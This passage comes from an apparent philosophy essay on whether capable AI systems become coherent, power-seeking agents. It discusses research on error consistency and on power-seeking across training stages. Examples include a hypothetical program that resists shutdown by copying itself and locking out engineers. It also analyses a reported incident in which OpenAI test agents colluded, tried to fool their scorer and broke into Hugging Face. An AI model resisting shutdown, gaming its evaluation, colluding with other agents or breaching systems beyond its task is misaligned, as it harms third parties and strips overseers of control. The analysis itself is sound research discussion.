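A coherent optimiser must also pursue the same goals each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models that fail at a task fail in the same way on every attempt, as we would expect if they were pursuing a wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the results spread around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. Another model answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time. Its average is correct, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9 and so is its average squared error. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by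 total error, so it is 0 per cent for the first model and 100 per cent for the second.

Because this is a share of the error, it can rise while the error falls:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Model 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |
| Model 3 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 75% |

Model 2 has less than half the error of Model 1 but is far more "incoherent" by this definition. Model 3 has the same incoherence score as Model 2, although its results vary the least of the three.

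The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. For multiple choice, they used a probability-based version of the formula, and other versions gave similar results.

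The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Harder questions generally take longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were less consistent.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on the easy questions their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although the researchers call this trend noisy.

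Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their grasp of where to go improved faster than their ability to keep going there reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an important exception for when developers train a system on the wrong objective. A very capable system might then reach that objective consistently, and bias would account for most of its error.

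Averaging several independent attempts also reduces variance, dividing it by the number of attempts. Averaging eight attempts by Model 2 would cut its variance from 0.03 to 0.00375 and its error-incoherence from 75 to about 27 per cent. This works for answers to questions, but a machine that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with seven others.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to the paper's definition of coherence. Under it, a model with a tiny error consisting almost entirely of variance would count as highly incoherent, even though it would be extremely good at what it does. The definition would also count a broken model that gives the same answer to every question as very coherent. In the comments, one of the researchers concedes that the word "coherence" caused confusion and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency"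 as a more precise name. The researcher also admits that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

In another reply, the team defends the measure. They argue that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but do not specifically target how it divides into bias and variance, so it is useful to know what the remaining failures look like. If a model's rare failures are mostly variance, separate copies of it are less likely to pursue the same wrong goal. This is a fair point about failures, but it does not help with a system that consistently succeeds at something its developers should not have asked for.

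*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison between long and short attempts. It argues that for many questions, a short plausible argument can lead to only a few of the possible answers, while a longer one could lead to almost any of them. The questions themselves would then make answers from longer attempts more varied for any model.

Bias and variance, the two parts of the error, also reveal little about a model's goals. Suppose two students both want to pass an exam. One who does not know an answer may guess differently each time, which produces high variance, while one with a misconception will make the same mistake each time, which produces high bias. The results on multiple-choice questions may therefore reflect a model's knowledge more than its goals. The software repairs are better evidence of goals, since they require a series of steps towards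 a result.

Even there, error-incoherence does not measure means-end coherence. Suppose a delivery robot takes a parcel to the wrong house on Monday and to a different wrong house on Tuesday. Its errors vary, but each day it may have charged its battery, planned a route and done everything else it believed necessary to reach the house it was aiming for. A coherent optimiser would have to aim for the same house on both days, but means-end coherence does not require this because it applies at a single time.

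### Power-seeking answers during training

If training a system to achieve results pushed it towards maximising, and maximisers tend to seek power, we might expect signs of power-seeking to increase during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have published versions from many stages of training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solutions to mathematical and programming problems that a computer can check.

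The researchers gave 16 versions of the model 76 test scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, self-replication, hacking and deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed reasoning of this kind.

| Stage of training | Responses showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After paired answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
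| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first and then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the first version and the last, the model stopped producing such reasoning in 13 scenarios and started in 3. Alparslan and colleagues give slightly different significance levels in different places, but by any of them the overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Harmful wording in some scenarios did not account for the fall. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5 per cent at the first stage to 22.4 per cent at the last.

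The peak is less certain than the decline. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of the final version's responses but on only 55 per cent at step 200, little better than the 50 per cent expected if both had judged by coin toss. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned at greater length, some of the fall might come from responses that were cut off before reaching a plan.

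These results concern instrumental convergence, and so premise (5), more than the axioms or the constitutive claim. They count against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking, at least for this model and these scenarios. But the training rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems, and power could have helped with few of them. The results might be different for a system trained to run a company for a year.

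A lower rate of resisting shutdown does not show that the model became worse at taking means to ends, either. A model that was asked to finish a project, but lets an engineer switch it off first, might have failed to see that shutdown would stop the project. It might also have understood this and given up the project, which is just as coherent as resisting.

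## Whether partly coherent systems escape both claims

The language models in these studies look partly coherent. They take means to ends in some tasks or attempts, but show no single stable set of goals across them. Even if such systems are too disorganised to be agents, they could still be dangerous, because a system could seek power over people without being an agent. Nor would being an agent guarantee that a system seeks such power.

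### Four cases

| | Would seek power over people | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | A system that intends to keep a shipping company dominant for ever | A robot that intends to deliver today's parcels |
| **Not an agent** | A maintenance program that botches most jobs but reliably prevents its own shutdown | A program that translates one sentence at a time |

The shipping system believes that regulators will break up the company unless it controls them, and it won't give up its end. The delivery robot is just as coherent, but it gives up the end of delivering the remaining parcels when the depot closes. The translation program has no ends, or none that last longer than a sentence.

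The maintenance program is supposed to order parts and replace faulty disks in a data centre, but nine times out of ten it stops pursuing the task halfway through. If agents must be mostly coherent, it is not an agent. Yet whenever someone schedules it for shutdown, it copies itself to another machine and locks the engineers out. Knowing whether it counts as an agent therefore tells us little about what it will do, and the same is true of Leffler's double, who ignores the instrumental norm for one minute a week.

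A constitutivist might reply that the program is an agent when it resists shutdown and less than an agent the rest of the time. That is reasonable, but we would then have to find out that the program is dangerous before we could identify it as an agent.

Partly coherent systems can belong in any of the four boxes. Even the shipping system might have its alarming goal in only one of every fifty runs.

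### A threshold or a matter of degree

The maintenance program is hard to classify partly because a threshold allows only a yes or a no. Shea's *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* instead treats agency as having several dimensions. One is how sophisticated a system's mechanisms are for representing goals and working out how to achieve them. Another is how sophisticated its mechanisms are for not undermining itself. For example, someone at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way to have much success with either.

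This kind of unity differs from means-end coherence. Suppose a program has two ends: to keep a warehouse's food frozen and to cut the warehouse's electricity bill. It turns the freezers off at noon to save money, on at one to save the food, and off again at two. Each action is a sensible means to one of its ends, so the program may never be means-end incoherent, but the food thaws and the bill barely falls.

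Shea thinks that such conflicts become a greater threat as the mechanisms for choosing actions become more complex, and that substantial incoherence is normal in humans. A thermostat can hardly undermine itself, because it has only one thing to do. Engineers who want sophisticated agents will therefore have to design or train them to stay coherent. This is a reason to expect partly coherent systems to become more coherent. It resembles the pressure that Grace describes, but it depends on engineers wanting their systems to work.

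If agency comes in degrees, a defender of premise (1) might say that the more of an agent something is, the more coherent it will be. Shea's account doesn't imply this, because a system could be excellent at planning and poor at keeping its goals in balance. The account may not settle whether such a system is more of an agent than a bee, which plans very little but seldom works against itself. Anyone assessing the system's risks would do better to measure the two abilities separately.

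Some people in AI safety go further and doubt that agency is a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is rather than what we find convenient. On this view, "agent" is shorthand for many facts about how a system makes decisions, just as Parfit thought that a person's identity over time consists only in certain other facts. The shorthand works well for human beings, who are much alike, but it may mislead us about machines. People who take the utility maximiser to be the ideal agent will tend to see every partly coherent system as an unfinished maximiser.

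Critics reply that many useful categories in biology have vague edges. They also argue that evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce things that pursue goals, and that companies have strong incentives to build such things whether or not philosophers call them agents. These points are compatible with the original doubt. Minimal constitutivism could also be true if agency has vague edges, since the rules of chess can govern the play of a child who only half knows them. Vague edges do more to weaken the inference from "this is an agent" to "this will be coherent", because two borderline agents may be borderline for different reasons.

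### Models, runs and groups

A developer can run one trained model thousands of times at once. Each run has its own instructions, its own record of what it has done, and a limit on how long it can continue. So before asking whether an AI system is coherent, we need to decide whether the agent is the model, a single run, or a group of runs.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant use the same model to negotiate a rent. The landlord's run intends to get more than £1,000 a month, while the tenant's run intends to keep the rent below that. If the model were one agent and knew it had both intentions, it would violate consistency of intentions. If each run is a separate agent, neither violates it, just as two barristers from the same chambers can argue opposite sides of a case. Treating the runs as the agents makes more sense here, because neither run's intentions guide the other's decisions.

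This changes how we should interpret the tests of language models. When a model ranks outcomes differently from one run to the next, the runs may be separate, short-lived agents with different ends rather than one incoherent agent. That would be reassuring about plans that take months, since no single run would last long enough to finish them, but less so if one run can leave instructions for the next.

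A group can also take the means to an end that none of its members has. For example, one run of an AI system might find a supplier, another place an order and a third arrange delivery. And coherent members can form an incoherent group, as Bales's three directors do when their majority votes form a cycle.

### A plan with twenty steps

Many people expect a partly coherent system to fail at anything complicated, and so be fairly harmless. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 necessary steps, and the system has a 0.95 probability of succeeding at each. If one failure ruins the plan, the system will succeed about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

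Now suppose the system can try each failed step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025. The probability that the whole plan succeeds becomes

(1 − 0.05²)²⁰ = 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The improvement depends on several assumptions. The system must notice every failure, a failed attempt must leave a second one possible, and the second attempt must have the same chance of success regardless of why the first one failed. Steps must also succeed or fail independently of one another. If we change the assumptions, the results change a good deal:

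| Situation | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| No retries | 36% |
| One retry after every failure | 95% |
| One retry, but the system notices only half its failures | 59% |
| One retry, but whatever caused the failure causes it again | 36% |
| No retries, but ten independent copies try and one success is enough | 99% |

Hägele and colleagues point out that real-world actions are often irreversible, which makes retries impossible. Defenders can exploit this. For example, a bank that freezes an account after one suspicious transfer stops a thief who needs two attempts.

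A system that retries a failed step has to keep its end after the setback, which means-end coherence does not require. But it only has to keep that end until the plan is finished. It could have had a different end the day before, and other runs of the same model could have different ends now. Coherence within one task may therefore be enough for serious harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and the reasons they gave. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had the records of about 1,300 runs, including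 the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked.

Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be beaten in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

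The agents seem to have been trying mainly to fool the program that would score them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right data without using the specified flaw. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the data, so they tried to learn how it worked and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have passed by just handing in the data.

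This mistake doesn't make them means-end incoherent, because means-end coherence depends on what an agent believes. Given their belief, it made sense to spend days working on deceiving the scorer. The attack is a less clear example of taking a necessary means, because agents often had no definite idea of how it would help and joined because they hoped to find something useful.

The agents were impressive but chaotic as a group. The one that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and much more time, which assigned work to many others. The agents agreed on rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, and some later signed their messages to prove who had sent them. But they also overwrote one another's work, saw patterns that weren't there, and ended some of their own runs by accident. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky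 proposal, then went ahead because none had answered.

Despite these failures, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. An agent that crashed could still leave the others information about what not to try. The group is closer to the ten copies in the table than to one system that has to get all 20 steps right.

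### What the agents were after

To work out what the agents wanted for its own sake, we have to separate their goals from their means and from the side effects of their actions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for identifying side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn down the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

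The test also counts means as intended. A robot that resists being switched off before it has fetched some coffee intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were sure to stay on anyway. To find out whether it also values staying on as an end, we could guarantee the coffee and see whether it still resisted.

Similarly, we could ask whether the July agents would have left Hugging Face alone if someone had guaranteed them a pass. OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not test this on it. The result might have been hard to interpret anyway. Ward and colleagues' proof that their behavioural test matches an agent's real intentions assumes that the agent would respond optimally to changes in its situation. A partly coherent agent might instead carry on with an attack that no longer served any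 of its goals.

The agents' written reasoning gives some indirect evidence. An AI system classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and many had more than one:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
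| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the software they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the records, and they warn that its analysis may have been too charitable.

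After one of the investigators wrote about the incident on Planned Obsolescence, a reader suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. That explains most of the table, but it doesn't easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent with a lot of time left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said training had taught the agents to collaborate in some circumstances.

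By contrast, another agent had prepared an experiment on the scorer that might have helped the group, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work because it estimated that the risk to its own task was greater than the likely benefit. So neither "pass my own test" nor "help the group" describes what all the agents were pursuing, although nearly all of them were runs of the same model. They may have had different final goals, the same goals with different weights, or different beliefs about what would help.

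The incident does show that a modest goal can lead to a search for power. Passing a test is a modest goal compared with turning all the metal on Earth into paperclips, yet two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or credentials. An agent can fetch milk from an open shop without controlling anyone, but if the shop is shut and the agent won't give up, breaking in may start to seem necessary. These agents didn't give up either, and impossible tasks seem to have had a similar effect on them.

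There is much less evidence that they wanted to escape human control. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some just waited for it to come back. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour.

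### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues' comparison with industrial accidents suggests a different kind of danger. A leak at a chemical plant may do terrible harm, but nobody was trying to cause it, and the chemicals don't search for another way out when an engineer closes a valve.

They argue that a language model is not naturally an optimiser. Before reinforcement learning, it is a system that moves from one state to the next, and only a tiny proportion of possible systems of this kind would optimise any fixed goal. Developers would have to work hard to produce one, and should not expect this to be easier than giving a model other properties they want. They also argue that small random errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

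The argument about proportions shows that coherence is unlikely to arise by chance, but developers are putting considerable effort into making AI agents effective. Only a tiny proportion of possible arrangements of electronic parts can add correctly, yet calculators are cheap because engineers look for the arrangements that work. The accumulation of errors is a better reason to expect accidents, although the 20-step example shows that simply retrying could remove much of it.

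They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, but they fit Shea's point that a more complicated system has more ways to work against itself.

If training on longer tasks teaches systems to correct their mistakes, future systems may be more coherent than present ones. Hägele and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this. When they let models reason for longer, the models' errors became slightly more consistent in every case except Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect the models had learned to backtrack and correct themselves. But this gain was much smaller than the loss of consistency when a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a question.

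The July agents could keep working on one problem for days, and OpenAI describes the main model as "highly-persistent". Training for persistence may have made the attack possible, but OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the model, and the published figures do not show what share of all the runs used that model. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched are known to have used the main message board, so even a very persistent model may not have behaved this way in most runs.

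The incident resembled an industrial accident in that nobody at OpenAI intended it and its causes included faulty test questions and software that failed to keep the agents apart. But when Hugging Face's defences blocked them, the agents looked for ways round, as burglars would, so a safety plan designed for random faults would not have been enough.

### Agents with many values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a different reason to doubt that capable systems will pursue a single goal. Living things have many partly independent ways of telling good from bad. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might poison it, while pain, curiosity and attachment guide other choices. Any one of these signals can be wrong, so evolution kept adding more and never combined them into a single utility function. According to the paper, no physical system could compute a realistic one,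 because the number of possible outcomes grows explosively as more factors interact. The paper concludes that this also rules out instrumental convergence.

This is a serious objection to the idea of a machine that consults a complete list of utilities before it acts, but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, because resources are also useful to creatures with many values. The paper attributes a drive for resources and dominance to natural selection, and mentions wars and coups as results. Humans fight those wars, and they have as many values as any creature, so having many values does not by itself prevent an agent from seeking power.

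The paper's case for expecting AI to be safer than people depends more on where an AI's goals come from. Language models do not have to keep themselves alive and take their goals from their users. Developers and customers select them for usefulness, which should make them submissive rather than domineering. This plausibly explains why a chatbot has no ambition to rule the world. But the July agents also got their task from people. They attacked another company without any apparent drive to survive or dominate, because they thought it might help them or other agents pass a test.

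Having several values didn't restrain the agents much either. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, although the message would have gone through a computer that the agents had already broken into. But most carried on, including one that noted the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and there were "peers doing it".
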